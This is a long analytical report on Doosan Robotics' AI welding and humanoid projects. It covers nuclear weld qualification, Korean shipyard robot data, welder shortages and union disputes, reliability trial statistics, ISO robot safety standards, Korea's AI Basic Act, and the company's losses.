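Before the main weld, a fitter lines up the parts, checks the gap between them and joins them with tack welds, usually a few centimetres long. A poor tack can crack or leave a flaw under the finished weld, so workers either grind it out later or shape its ends so that the next pass melts into them. The fitter spends most of the job measuring and aligning and welds only briefly, so a robot that only makes the tacks would save little time.

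Preheating protects the steel from cracking. Moisture and dirt bring hydrogen into the molten metal, and if a thick part cools quickly, the hydrogen stays trapped and can crack the hardened steel hours or days later. Workers therefore heat the joint with gas burners or electric pads, often to 120–200 °C, and keep it hot throughout welding. Electric pads can already hold the temperature with little human help, so a cobot would save more work where somebody now moves a gas burner over the part by hand. After welding, vessel steels usually need several hours of heat treatment at around 600 °C, which a faster robot would not shorten.

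Doosan Enerbility could try the robots on new nuclear work. On 29 October 2026 it announced a contract to make the upper part of the reactor vessels for the American company NuScale, according to 세계일보's *두산에너빌리티, 美 뉴스케일파워 SMR 첫 상업용 원자로 본 제작 착수*. NuScale designs small modular reactors, whose main components come from a factory as finished modules. If customers order many identical modules, the same welds will recur, making it easier to collect training data and recover the cost of automation. Repeated welds also make conventional robot programs more attractive, since engineers have to write them only once.

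Changwon, where Doosan Enerbility has its headquarters, is also getting a public centre for making small reactors with the help of robots. 이 (2026) reports in *경남도 ‘SMR 로봇활용 제작지원센터’ 착공* that construction began on 30 November.

### Qualifying a weld for a nuclear plant

Korean nuclear manufacturers follow KEPIC, the Korea Electric Power Industry Code. Its welding rules largely correspond to those of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which American customers require. A manufacturer first has to qualify the welding procedure:

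1. Engineers write a specification that covers the metal, filler wire, preheating, current, heat treatment and other conditions.
2. A welder or machine makes a test piece under these conditions, and the manufacturer records the actual values.
3. A laboratory cuts strips from the weld, pulls some until they break and bends others to open up hidden flaws. For reactor steels it also strikes notched samples with a pendulum to measure toughness.
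4. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may use the procedure in production within set limits.

The limits apply to the code's "essential variables", and a change beyond the limits requires a new test piece. Examples include a large drop in preheating temperature and, for steel that must meet a toughness requirement, an increase in heat input.

Suppose the test piece qualified a maximum heat input of 1,500 joules per millimetre, and the robot welds at 250 amperes and 28 volts, or 7,000 watts. It must then travel at least 7,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 4.7 millimetres a second. A robot that has learned to slow down at wide gaps could drop below this speed and exceed the qualified heat input.

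The rules on movement are much looser. For common arc processes, ASME generally treats weaving and the change from manual to automatic welding as non-essential. The manufacturer has to update the written procedure but need not make a new test piece, although a customer may ask for more. The 95% path agreement that Doosan Robotics is aiming for therefore contributes little to nuclear qualification, and much less than control of heat input does.

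Under the code, people need a qualification too, either as a welder, who guides the torch by hand, or as a welding operator, who runs a machine. Both make a test weld, which an inspector examines by bending samples or by X-ray or ultrasound. The qualification lapses if the person does not use the process for six months. The robot does not get this qualification, so a qualified operator will still have to be in charge of it.

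A conventional robot can use the same program for the test piece and the production weld, so the test is a good guide to how the production weld will turn out. A learned policy chooses new movements for every joint, so one good test piece is a weaker guide to later welds. The next joint may have a gap that the policy handles badly.

Doosan Robotics could deal with this by using ordinary software to keep the network's choices of current, speed and torch angle within fixed limits. Engineers would freeze the network after testing and repeat the tests whenever they retrained it. The tests should also include joints with the largest gaps and misalignments the procedure allows. The existing codes may permit such a system, but the customer and the independent inspector would have to accept it.

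Inspectors also check the production welds. They must inspect the most important joints in a reactor vessel through their full thickness, usually by X-ray, and check the surface for cracks with dye or magnetic particles. These checks make it less likely that hidden defects from a badly trained robot go unnoticed, but they don't reduce the cost of repairing them.

김 lists "nuclear quality certification" among Doosan Robotics' goals. This could mean a qualified welding procedure for a few joints, which is realistic within 45 months, or a much broader approval of the company's quality system, which would cover record-keeping, purchasing and staff training as well as welding.

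### Welding robots in Korean shipyards

Most published Korean figures on welding robots come from shipyards. Like reactor makers, shipyards weld thick steel in varying shapes, although inspectors usually accept more weld flaws in a ship's hull than in a reactor. The table shows four deployments. The shipbuilders supplied all the performance figures, and the journalists who visited saw the robots working but did not test them.

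| Yard and task | Robots | Reported result | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Samho, indoor plate welding | 90 | 15 minutes per joint, against 13 for a veteran; one tenth of the defects | Entering job data, starting each job |
| HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, panel shop | 12 | Over three times the productivity of manual or carriage welding | Choosing settings; one worker watches four robots |
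| HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, cobots | Not given | About 40% higher productivity | Carrying the robot, entering sequence and settings; one worker runs about two |
| Hanwha Ocean, pipe-welding cobots | Not given | Up to 30% less process time | Mounting a guide, adjusting current and angle |

The Samho figures come from 동아일보's *결함은 10분의 1로, 효율은 20%↑…HD현대삼호에 AI 용접 ‘로봇 반장’ 떴다* (2026). The robot takes 15 minutes per joint, compared with 13 for an experienced welder, but it works without breaks, and the company says it does up to twice as much in a day. Doing twice as much would take about 2.3 times as many hours of welding. Doosan Robotics could likewise halve the number of days a component spends in welding by running the robot at night, without halving the hours of welding.

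Samho also says that a hull block now takes five days instead of six, but its AI robots do only 10% of the indoor welding. Even if that 10% took no time, it could hardly cut the average time per block by a sixth. The robots may work on a step that delays the rest of the work, or the five-day figure may apply only to blocks on which they do most of the welding. Other improvements could also have contributed.

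The drop in defects is more relevant to nuclear work. Samho entered the speeds and techniques of its best welders into the system, so the robots apply them every time. A company manager said the benefits became stable once the yard had more than 50 robots. Doosan Enerbility's nuclear centre will probably start with only a few robots, so it may not see the same effect during the trial.

Hanwha Ocean's pipe-welding cobots are the closest match to Doosan Robotics' plan, because they follow uneven gaps on curved joints. The yard introduced them in 2019, mainly to make up for a loss of skilled workers. Kim Dong-young, a welding researcher at the company, told The Asia Business Daily that the robots weld about as fast as people but save time in finding the position and setting up. Early on, many workers thought a person was faster, because the equipment was heavy and useful for few jobs. Later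 models were lighter, and a manager with over 30 years' experience said some welders now feel they can't work when the robot breaks down.

*사람은 지휘·로봇이 용접* (최, 2026) describes the two kinds of robot at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries in Ulsan. The panel-shop robots hang from a crane, take the weld positions from the design data and correct them with sensors. The cobots have no access to the design data, so a worker types in the order and settings of the welds. This extra work may partly explain why the cobots gain so much less.

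A 40% rise in productivity means that the same work takes 71% of the time (1 ÷ 1.4), a saving of 29%. Hanwha's best case is a 30% saving, so two large shipbuilders report almost the same result from cobots. Doosan Robotics wants to save at least 50%, which would require at least doubling productivity. Automatic path planning could provide some of the additional saving by removing the manual set-up, but preheating and nuclear inspections add time that the shipyard figures do not include.

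In June 2026 an HD Hyundai Heavy employee made a larger claim, that one young worker with several robots had replaced seven skilled workers on one process. According to 아시아투데이's *용접은 로봇이, 판단은 AI가*, the company also said that daily output on the day shift had risen from about 500 to 750 tonnes. If both figures described the same process, each worker would produce more than ten times as much as before. They probably describe different parts of the factory, and neither is a good guide to how much labour a single cobot saves.

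Shipbuilders' automation rates should also be read with care. The Dong-Ilbo's *Hanwha Ocean advances robotics at Geoje shipyard* (2026) reports that 67% of Hanwha's indoor welding is automated, with a target of full automation by 2030. HD Hyundai Heavy estimates that 75% of its indoor work is automated, but this includes cutting as well as welding. Much of this equipment is simple machinery that needs no AI. HD Hyundai Heavy's figure falls to about 15% for outdoor welding, where blocks differ and heat distorts the steel.

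Most of HD Hyundai Heavy Industries' 260 or so robots still follow fixed programs, according to Shin Sang-beom, an executive there, at a press briefing that 최 (2026) covered in *HD현대중공업 "내년 상반기 '피지컬AI' 기반 로봇 모델 현장 적용"*. The company plans to introduce a robot that adjusts current, voltage and speed by itself in the first half of 2027. It would use several sensors to detect what skilled welders notice, such as falling droplets, the sound of the arc and the flight of the sparks.

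Hanwha Ocean commissioned a similar system for cobots from the software company NC AI, as 박 (2026) reports in *NC AI, 한화오션 최첨단 용접 로봇 AI 두뇌 개발한다*. HD Hyundai is also developing a two-legged welding robot with the American company Persona AI. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai Moving Forward with Humanoid Welding Robot for Shipyards* (2026) says HD Hyundai's shipbuilding arm will train its AI on data from real welding work. Shin expects trials from 2027 and wide use of mobile robots around 2030.

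Doosan Robotics' welding project will end in about mid-2030, so large shipbuilders may have their own working systems before the company can offer them one. Its experience with nuclear quality rules could still help it win customers in plant construction, where documentation requirements are often demanding.

### AI-controlled robots on production lines

The best-known factory trial of 2026 involved a much easier task. Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested a humanoid called Apollo 2 on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot moved metal brackets from bins into trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the robot had a 96% success rate and that DeepMind describes the work as a pilot.

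Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly in a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. This is encouraging for Doosan Robotics' own two-armed humanoid, which may get similar jobs, because trained robots can evidently do useful work outside the laboratory.

Success at handling brackets is weak evidence that a robot can weld, because mistakes in the two tasks have such different consequences. A camera can usually detect that a bracket is missing or in the wrong place, and the robot can pick it up again. A lack of fusion inside a weld is invisible from outside, and correcting it means grinding out good metal along with the bad. Brackets also keep their shape while the robot handles them, whereas each welding pass changes the part and therefore the conditions for the next pass. A 4% failure rate may be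 tolerable if a person can correct a tray in seconds, but in a nuclear weld, defects along 4% of the length could mean several repairs on every component.

Seongwon, a Korean maker of stainless steel pipes, uses AI to support welding decisions that skilled workers used to make by eye, 아시아투데이 reports from an industry ministry conference. People still make the decisions. Doosan Robotics could begin in the same way, with a robot that proposes a path and settings for a welder to approve. The welder's corrections would be useful for training, but this approach would save less labour.

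### How short of welders is Korea?

Park In-won, Doosan Robotics' president, justified the projects by citing a shortage of workers and the ageing of skilled ones. The Straits Times' *South Korea’s shipyards are booming. But where are the workers?* (2026) reports that the shipbuilding workforce has shrunk by 44% in a decade, while the yards have orders for at least three years. HD Hyundai Heavy says more than 500 of its skilled workers retire every year.

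Employers described a similar situation in November 2022, when the Korea Enterprises Federation surveyed 415 companies in four industries. In shipbuilding, 52.2% said they were short of staff, and nearly all of these lacked production workers, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *일할 사람이 없다* (2022). The most common explanation among shipbuilders was that people often quit or retired. The survey is four years old, and the federation, as an employers' association, has an interest in looser hiring rules. Companies also reported whether they felt short of workers, which is less exact than counting the vacancies they could not fill at a given wage.

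Foreign workers have filled much of the gap. Their share of the shipbuilding workforce grew from 3.2% in 2007 to 22.7% in 2024, according to industry figures in 고's *K-조선 ‘외국인 고용 딜레마’*. About 13,000 have visas for skilled work and 8,000 for unskilled work. The government removed the limit on skilled visas in 2022 but now wants to reduce their number in stages. An industry representative quoted in 김's *설연휴에도 24시간 가동 조선소...李대통령 고용 지적에 업계 '고심'* fears that Koreans will not take the welding and painting jobs. The planned visa cuts could therefore worsen the shortage in the next few years, even if the number of retirements stays the same.

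Replacing an experienced welder is slow. According to the state-run Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, production workers such as welders need at least two to three years of training. *슈퍼사이클' 올라탄 K-조선‥숙련공 없는 '모래성 호황' 우려* gives five years or more for difficult welds. Few foreign workers stay that long, so shipyards often lose them just as they become most useful.

Pay explains much of the problem. According to the institute, experienced workers at subcontractors earn around 50 million won a year, compared with over 120 million for direct employees of the big shipyards. Subcontractors do more than 80% of shipyard production. Park Jong-sik of the Korea Labour Institute told The Straits Times that keeping young workers is an even bigger problem than finding them, and that training schemes will achieve little without better wages and conditions.

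Some young Koreans are willing to become welders. HD Hyundai Heavy's free three-month course, which guarantees a job with the company or one of its subcontractors, attracted 2.5 to three times as many applicants as it had places. Only about 90 people have taken part since July 2026, but the demand suggests that a guaranteed job helps attract people to the trade.

These figures describe shipyards, so they support the general claim about Korean industry better than the specific case for nuclear welding robots. Doosan Robotics' announcement does not give the ages of Doosan Enerbility's welders or the number of positions that Enerbility cannot fill. Nuclear manufacturers need fewer welders than shipyards but require stricter qualifications, so they could have a serious shortage even with few total vacancies. They could also avoid much of that shortage by paying enough to attract experienced people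 from other industries.

Robots could worsen the shortage of experts. Beginners learn on simple welds before moving to difficult ones, so if robots take over the simple welds, fewer people will get that practice. Doosan Robotics will still need experts to demonstrate how to weld new joints, judge the results and repair defects. Doosan Enerbility may have to reserve some simple welds for trainees, although this would reduce the saving from the robots.

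### Jobs and the ownership of skill

Unions dispute how companies introduce robots and who benefits from workers' knowledge. In January 2026 the Hyundai Motor union declared that not one humanoid robot would enter the factories without a labour-management agreement. Hyundai had presented plans to mass-produce Atlas, the humanoid developed by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and use it on production lines. The company's collective agreement already requires the two sides to decide jointly on matters that affect employment, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports.

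The union calculated that covering one position around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year. A Kyunghyang Shinmun editorial puts the price of an Atlas at about 200 million won, plus 14 million a year for maintenance. On these figures the robot would pay for itself within a year, but only if it did the work of all three people at their speed and hardly ever stopped. That assumption is too generous for welding, because the shipyard robots have to be set up and watched.

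Yang Kyung-soo, who heads the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, took a softer line in February. He told reporters that the unions did not want to obstruct technology and were asking for enough deliberation, according to ETNews. The Korean Metal Workers' Union, which belongs to his confederation, turned this into bargaining demands that employers announce AI systems in advance, assess their effects on jobs together with the union, and disclose what data the systems collect about workers.

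A separate conflict over the use of recorded skill began in April 2026, when the industry ministry announced a programme to turn master workers' tacit knowledge into AI models. The ministry is spending 48 billion won on 30 one-year projects, at 1.6 billion each. Kyunghyang Shinmun found that the call for projects contained no rules on paying the workers or sharing the gains. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions warned that companies could keep all the profit, and its manufacturing unions asked the ministry to suspend the programme until labour and management had discussed it.

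According to OhmyNews, unions fear that AI will take over even highly skilled work and weaken workers' control over their jobs. They want prior consent and fair compensation for the use of workers' knowledge. They also object that eye-tracking, voice and movement recordings could become permanent surveillance, which managers might use in appraisals or redundancies, and they complain that the ministry planned the programme without them.

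The minister, Kim Jung-kwan, replied that the programme was not optional and that he would consult and persuade the unions, as 배 reports in *산업부, 제조 암묵지 기반 AI모델 개발 본격 추진…올해 480억원 투입*. The ministry argues that workers' knowledge will disappear when they retire unless it is recorded. This is a good reason to record it, but it does not settle who should be paid. At the ministry's later conference, participants agreed that workers should be compensated appropriately and informed early.

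Some skilled workers support such projects. At the press-parts maker DK, researchers are combining video, workers' spoken explanations and machine data to record how experts trace the causes of defects. Song Gi-dae, a master worker there, told 세계일보 that the records could help younger colleagues with similar problems. Experts check and correct the AI's conclusions, and the partners want at least 1,500 expert-approved cases. If Doosan Robotics also recorded its welders' reasons, it would take even more of their knowledge.

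Doosan Robotics' welding project belongs to a different programme, so the ministry's rules for the skill-data projects would not automatically apply, but the same questions will arise when Doosan Enerbility's welders wear sensors for the recordings. A clear agreement could entitle the welders to payment for demonstrations and a share of the proceeds if Doosan Robotics sells the trained system to other companies. It could also forbid the use of the data in appraisals. This would benefit the company too, because welders who expect the project to harm them have little reason to demonstrate their best work.

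Shipbuilders reply that robots relieve a shortage and remove dangerous work. Shin said that HD Hyundai Heavy's robots are meant to help new workers and that employees who first feared for their jobs now find the work easier. The company wants to raise productivity by more than 30% while keeping its staff numbers the same and expanding from 260 robots to nearly 3,000 by 2030. That plan does not require dismissals, but with over 500 skilled workers retiring each year, a company can reduce its workforce by 2,000 in four years by not replacing them. A promise to avoid dismissals would therefore give young applicants little security.

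Park of the Korea Labour Institute does not expect automation to reduce shipyards' need for workers by more than 30%, because machines are less useful once the hull has taken shape. His figure is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare yards or processes that adopted robots early with similar ones that adopted them later. They would also have to count subcontractors' jobs, because a shipbuilder could report a stable workforce while its subcontractors lost most of the work.

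## Test runs and safety certification

Doosan Robotics wants the robots with the Korean chip to run for 72 hours without interruption at two or more sites and to obtain international safety certification before it starts selling them in 2031. The trial will be much shorter than the several years Korean shipyards have had to find problems with their welding cobots.

### What is public about the trial

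고 and NewsTomato's *두산로보틱스, 직접 판단·용접 로봇 만든다…국책과제 2건 수주* (2026) both give the length of the trial, 72 hours, and the minimum number of sites. The 72 hours probably applies to each site. Neither source specifies the task, the number of robots or which of the four planned machines will take part. Since 진 counts Doosan Robotics as one of the two demand companies, one of the sites could be its own factory, where its engineers would be nearby.

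The pass criteria are also unknown, and the trial's difficulty depends on them. "Uninterrupted" could mean that the computer never crashes, that the arm never stops, or that the robot handles every part correctly. A robot that picks up a part every 30 seconds would go through 8,640 parts in 72 hours. At the 96% success rate of the Apollo humanoid at Mercedes-Benz, it would fail with about 346 of them, possibly without ever stopping.

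Human help matters just as much when judging a test run. Refilling a bin is normal factory work, but a worker who frees a jammed part and restarts the robot is correcting a failure. An engineer who takes over by remote control keeps a failure from showing up in the results.

The Korea Institute of Industrial Technology, a partner in the robot-chip project, is more specific about what it will test in a separate trial of humanoids and other advanced robots at factories in Ansan. It wants to verify the robots' success rate, productivity, quality, cost and safety. Doosan Robotics could use the same measures and also count the times a person had to step in.

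### How much 72 hours can prove

If a robot fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, engineers commonly set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If a robot runs for 72 hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 72, or about 0.042 failures an hour. This shows only that the mean time between failures is at least about 24 hours. Two clean runs total 144 hours and raise that minimum to about 48 hours, but a robot that stopped every other day would still be a nuisance in most factories.

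The same formula gives the chance that robots of different quality pass:

| True mean time between failures | Passes one 72-hour run | Passes two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5% | 0.2% |
| 72 hours | 37% | 14% |
| 500 hours | 87% | 75% |
| 5,000 hours | 99% | 97% |

The trial would catch most robots that are very unreliable, but it can hardly distinguish a robot that fails every three weeks from one that fails every seven months.

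To demonstrate a mean of 5,000 hours between failures, roughly a year of two-shift work, Doosan Robotics would need about 15,000 robot-hours without a failure. That would take one robot 21 months or 20 robots about a month. One failure would raise the requirement to about 23,700 hours.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** Real machines often have more failures at the beginning, from faulty parts, and again after years of wear. Three days are too short to wear out a gearbox or a cable.
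- **The robots are comparable.** Adding up the hours from two sites makes sense only if the robots and their work are similar. If all four machines ran at both sites, the total would be 576 hours, but it would apply only to faults they share, such as a crash of the common chip.
- **Failed attempts count.** A robot with a mean of 72 hours has a 37% chance of passing at the first attempt, but a 75% chance of passing at least once in three. Doosan Robotics should therefore report every attempt.

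A short run can still reveal problems that build up over hours, such as a chip overheating inside a closed housing or a program failing to release memory it no longer needs. With 8 gigabytes free, a leak of 150 megabytes an hour would fill the memory after 53 hours, so a three-day trial would expose it, but a leak of 50 megabytes an hour would take 160 hours and go unnoticed. Running for three days and nights also exposes the cameras to changing light.

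The trial can reveal more about frequent task errors than about breakdowns. If the robot handled all 8,640 parts correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be 3 ÷ 8,640, or about one error in 2,900 parts. That limit applies to normal production only if the parts and their positions vary as much in the trial, so that the robot isn't mostly repeating one easy case.

### The safety standards for robot arms

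"International safety certification" most probably refers to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, although Doosan Robotics has not named a standard or a certifier. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard, and independent testing companies issue the certificates.

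ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that Part 1 does not treat the robot as a complete machine. A certified cobot can still be dangerous if it is fitted with a knife or placed where it can trap a person against a wall, so whoever builds the workcell has to assess those risks separately.

In Korea, certification can help a factory use a robot without a safety fence. Workplace safety rules normally require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an operating robot, but the labour ministry can accept a robot without one if it meets Korean or international safety standards.

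ISO 10218 relies on ISO 13849, which rates the safety-related parts of a control system from a to e. This rating, called a performance level (PL), mainly reflects how often a function may fail dangerously. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for nearly every safety function. The 2025 edition assigns each function a default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee. The last column adds the limits from ISO 13849.

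| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop, for example when someone enters the area | PL d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d | Fewer than 1 |

A designer may choose a different performance level (PL) but must then carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. The new Class I covers very weak robots, for which PL b is usually enough. Arms that lift 10 or 20 kilograms almost certainly belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements.

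Nobody can demonstrate PL d with a test run, because by the formula above it would take 3 million failure-free hours, or nearly 42,000 clean runs of 72 hours. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from data on the electronic components, and add duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests so that one fault does not disable the protection. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because the network can make a dangerous decision even when every component is working correctly.

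The European Union listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the new Machinery Regulation takes over on 20 January 2027. Robots launched in 2031 will have to comply with the new regulation. ISO also reviews its standards at least every five years, so Doosan Robotics may have to certify its robots to a revised edition.

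### How fast a cobot may touch a person

Cobots often work without a fence. Some slow down or stop when a person comes near, while others limit the force of a collision. For those that limit force, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set pain-based limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. ISO has now incorporated the specification's content into ISO 10218.

The specification treats the body as a spring. The collision energy must not exceed the energy that the spring absorbs at the permitted force:

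½μv² = F² ÷ 2k, so v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F the permitted force and k the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R:

μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

For m_R, the specification takes half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the load. Suppose a cobot with 20 kilograms of moving parts carries a 10-kilogram load and hits someone in the chest:

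1. m_R = 20 ÷ 2 + 10 = 20 kg
2. ISO/TS 15066 gives m_H = 40 kg and k = 25,000 N/m for the chest, so μ ≈ 13.3 kg.
3. The permitted force in a brief collision is 280 newtons.
4. v = 280 ÷ √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 m/s

The robot may move at about 490 millimetres a second if the contact surface is broad and blunt. If a corner of the load touches only 0.2 square centimetres of the chest muscle, the pressure limit of 340 newtons per square centimetre allows a force of 68 newtons. The permitted speed then falls to about 120 millimetres a second, so a speed that is safe with a padded gripper can be too fast when the gripper holds a metal bracket.

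The formula applies when the body can move away from the robot. If the robot clamps a person against a table, the permitted force on the chest is only 140 newtons. Engineers normally use a force gauge to check places where clamping could happen.

### Why a welding torch needs other protection

A torch moving at 5 millimetres a second is well within these speed limits, but it can burn a worker who touches it even lightly. The arc also damages unprotected eyes and skin with ultraviolet light, throws out hot metal and produces fumes. Even with the arc off, a wire sticking out of the torch can puncture skin, and a preheated component stays hot enough to burn.

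A welding cobot needs screens to block the arc's light, fume extraction and a device that switches off the arc when someone enters the area. The ability to share a workspace with people is therefore much less useful in welding than in other cobot jobs, although workers can still guide the arm by hand while the arc is off.

ISO 10218-2 covers little of this. ISO (2025) excludes the hazards of processing metal, of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal, and of non-ionising radiation, which includes the arc's ultraviolet light. The exclusions also affect the customers Doosan Robotics hopes to win with the new chip:

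- Hazards from use in nuclear environments are outside the standard. Doosan Enerbility's workshop probably doesn't count as one, but the inside of a power station would.
- The standard leaves out hygiene-related hazards, so a biopharmaceutical plant will have further requirements.
- It does not apply to military uses of robots, although a cobot in an arms factory is probably still an ordinary industrial robot.

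The certificate will be necessary for these markets, but each customer will want additional evidence.

### Limiting a learned model from outside

A robot with a learned model can still meet ISO 10218 if a separate safety controller can override the model. The control software keeps the model's commands within the robot's limits. The safety controller then checks the actual movement, typically with two independent position measurements for each joint. If the arm moves too fast, presses too hard or leaves its permitted space, the safety controller cuts the motor power and applies the brakes.

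For example, if the model commands a speed of 1,000 millimetres a second in an area with a limit of 250, the control software should reduce the speed. If that software fails, the safety controller stops the arm. The certifier can verify this protection without understanding how the model generated the command.

Combining AI and motor control on one chip makes it harder to keep the safety functions separate. If they were on the same chip, a fault in the shared power supply or memory could disable both the motor control and the safety functions that guard against such faults. To prevent this, Mobilint would have to build an isolated, self-checking area into the chip and prove that it is independent. A separate safety chip would cost a little more but would be much easier to certify, and delays in the AI chip would hold up less of the safety work.

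Mantis Robotics (2026) has already obtained certification for the MR-1, an arm it markets as physical AI. The testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all 47 safety functions at PL d. The MR-1 can carry 5 kilograms and slows down when its sensors detect an object nearby. Mantis's announcement is about this detection system and gives no evidence that a certifier approved how a learned model chooses movements for a task. The certification supports the view that AI robots can be certified, and that the certificate covers the safeguards around the AI.

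The safety controller cannot prevent mistakes that stay within its speed and force limits. A robot can slowly put the wrong part into a machine, press the wrong button or release a heavy load above someone's foot. A welding robot can also miss the joint, a mistake that the qualification rules for nuclear welds exist to address.

If Doosan Robotics retrains the model but leaves the safety controller unchanged, the arm's certificate can usually remain valid, but the results of the 72-hour trial apply only to the old model. The new model may grip parts differently or move a sharp tool closer to people, so the factory may also have to repeat its risk assessment. As with the welding model, Doosan Robotics could keep the network frozen between retrainings and run new tests after each one. It could also keep the previous version available.

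An update could also change the safety limits, by mistake or through an attack. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore includes requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. Running the AI without a cloud connection reduces this risk, but the robots will still receive updates some other way.

### Standards for humanoids

A walking robot may fall on someone if it loses power, whereas an ordinary cobot stops safely. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the project began in May 2025 and should lead to publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, which still needs further rounds of comment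 and voting.

ISO 25785-1 classifies robots by how they stay upright, regardless of how human they look. It will not apply to Doosan's humanoid if, as seems likely, the robot stands on a wheeled base that stays upright without power. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, for other industrial mobile robots, but it is only a working draft. ISO 10218-2 does not fill the gap because it excludes the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform.

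Doosan Robotics could certify the arms to ISO 10218 and assess the moving base separately, but it would still have to examine how they interact. Two outstretched arms carrying a heavy load can tip a base that is stable at rest, especially if the base brakes hard. Cutting the power immediately may therefore not always be the safest way to stop this robot.

A standard published in 2028 would leave more than two years before the robot's planned launch. That schedule is tight, and workable only if Doosan's engineers follow the drafts while they design the robot. The humanoid that the company wants to launch with NVIDIA in 2028 will have less time.

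China may produce competing rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft plan from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 important humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' abilities. These grades would help buyers because safety certificates contain almost no information about how well a robot works. But if the Chinese tests differed from ISO's, exporters such as Doosan Robotics might have to test their robots twice.

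### Research and guidance on learned control

Research is making learned models safer, but they are still far from meeting the requirements for a safety function. *SafeVLA* (2025) penalised a vision-language-action model for dangerous behaviour during training in simulation. This cut the accumulated penalty for safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, without lowering the success rate. The improvement is worth having in addition to a safety controller, but the remaining violations would be much too frequent for PL d.

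*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested how robot models cope with small changes in simulated tasks. Models that succeeded about 95% of the time fell below 30% under modest changes, particularly to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A 72-hour trial with a fixed camera and starting position could miss this weakness. Doosan Robotics should move the camera slightly and vary the lighting during the run, since both would change in a busy factory.

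*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. It also found that the research was slow to take up the main safety standards. ISO has set up a working group on data sets for humanoids, and Franklin expects it to discuss what data are needed to make their AI safe and reliable.

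Official guidance favours keeping AI out of the final safety decision. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to prevent AI failures from disrupting critical operations. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding, requires an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning. Manufacturers can avoid this assessment by using conventional software for these functions, which gives Doosan Robotics a strong commercial reason to do so.

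### Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to Doosan Robotics because the company develops AI and sells products containing it, but the Act's strictest duties will probably not apply to most of the planned robots.

Those duties include risk management, human oversight and documentation. They apply to "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in an area the law lists. The list includes healthcare, transport and hiring, but not manufacturing in general, so a cobot that loads a machine tool can fall outside the definition even though it could injure someone.

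The list includes the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities, but how this applies to robots in nuclear work is less clear. A robot that welds components in Doosan Enerbility's workshop is probably outside this category because the workshop is not a nuclear facility, while one that does safety-related work in a nuclear power station could be covered. If Doosan Enerbility used AI to appraise welders from their recorded movements, that system might also count as high-impact, because the list includes assessments with a major effect on individual rights. Companies must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry for a ruling.

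The act has separate safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/500 of that threshold. A robot that answers workers in generated speech would probably have to disclose that it uses generative AI, which is easy to do.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Workplace safety law, product liability and the customer's requirements will influence the design of an ordinary factory cobot far more.

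## Company accounts and market evidence

Doosan Robotics cannot sell a robot with the Korean chip before 2031. Until then it has to earn money from its existing products, which currently lose money. As of March 2026, the company had not made an operating profit in any quarter since it listed on the Seoul stock exchange in October 2023, according to *From Heavy Industry to Humanoids* (Kim, 2026).

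### Sales and losses

| | Revenue (billion won) | Operating loss (billion won) | Loss per 100 won of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 36 won |
| 2024 | 46.8 | 41.2 | 88 won |
| 2025 | 33.0 | 59.5 | 180 won |
| January–September 2026 | 49.1 | 39.9 | 81 won |

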